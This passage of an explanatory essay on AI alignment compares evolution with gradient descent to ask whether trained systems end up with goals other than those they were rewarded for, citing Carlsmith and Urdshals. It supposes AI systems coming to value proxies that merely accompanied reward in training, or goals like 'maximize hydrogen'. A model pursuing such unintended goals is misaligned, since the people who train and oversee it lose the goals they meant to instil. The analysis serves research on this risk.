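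If the simplicity bias were very strong and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training might produce a system with that goal even if it had only been rewarded for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and notes that human goals don't fit the pattern either, because most of them are obviously connected to survival and reproduction.

### From evolved minds to trained ones

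Humans are an example of a search producing a mind whose goals differ from what the search selected for. The same may happen in AI, but one reason it happened in humans doesn't apply there, which is that a genome can't point to concepts the brain hasn't learned yet. Gradient descent can keep adjusting a network that already has a concept of honesty, and can strengthen the connections between that concept and the network's decisions.

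Such an adjustment may take very little information. Urdshals and colleagues cite a language model with 335 million parameters that engineers could adapt to a new task by adjusting only 200 numbers, with 90% of the performance they would get from adjusting every parameter. At 32 bits each, those numbers total 6,400 bits. Trained systems may still end up with crude substitutes for the intended goal, but limited capacity wouldn't be the cause. More likely, the substitute and the intended goal earned the same reward throughout training, like the sand and the camel.

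For some questions, gradient descent is better compared with a person's learning in one lifetime than with evolution. A brain, like a network in training, learns from frequent feedback and does not need to compress the result for the next generation. It also has many connections to adjust, some 10¹⁴ synapses. The comparison is imperfect, because evolution shaped the brain's layout and rewards, and brains may not learn by anything like gradient descent.

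An inference from evolution to AI is weak unless evolution and AI training share the feature it depends on. Innate human drives like hunger are therefore weak evidence that trained systems will have short, crude goals, because that inference depends on the small genome, which trained systems lack. The prediction that trained systems may come to value things that merely accompanied success in training is better supported, since it depends only on selection by results, which evolution and training share.
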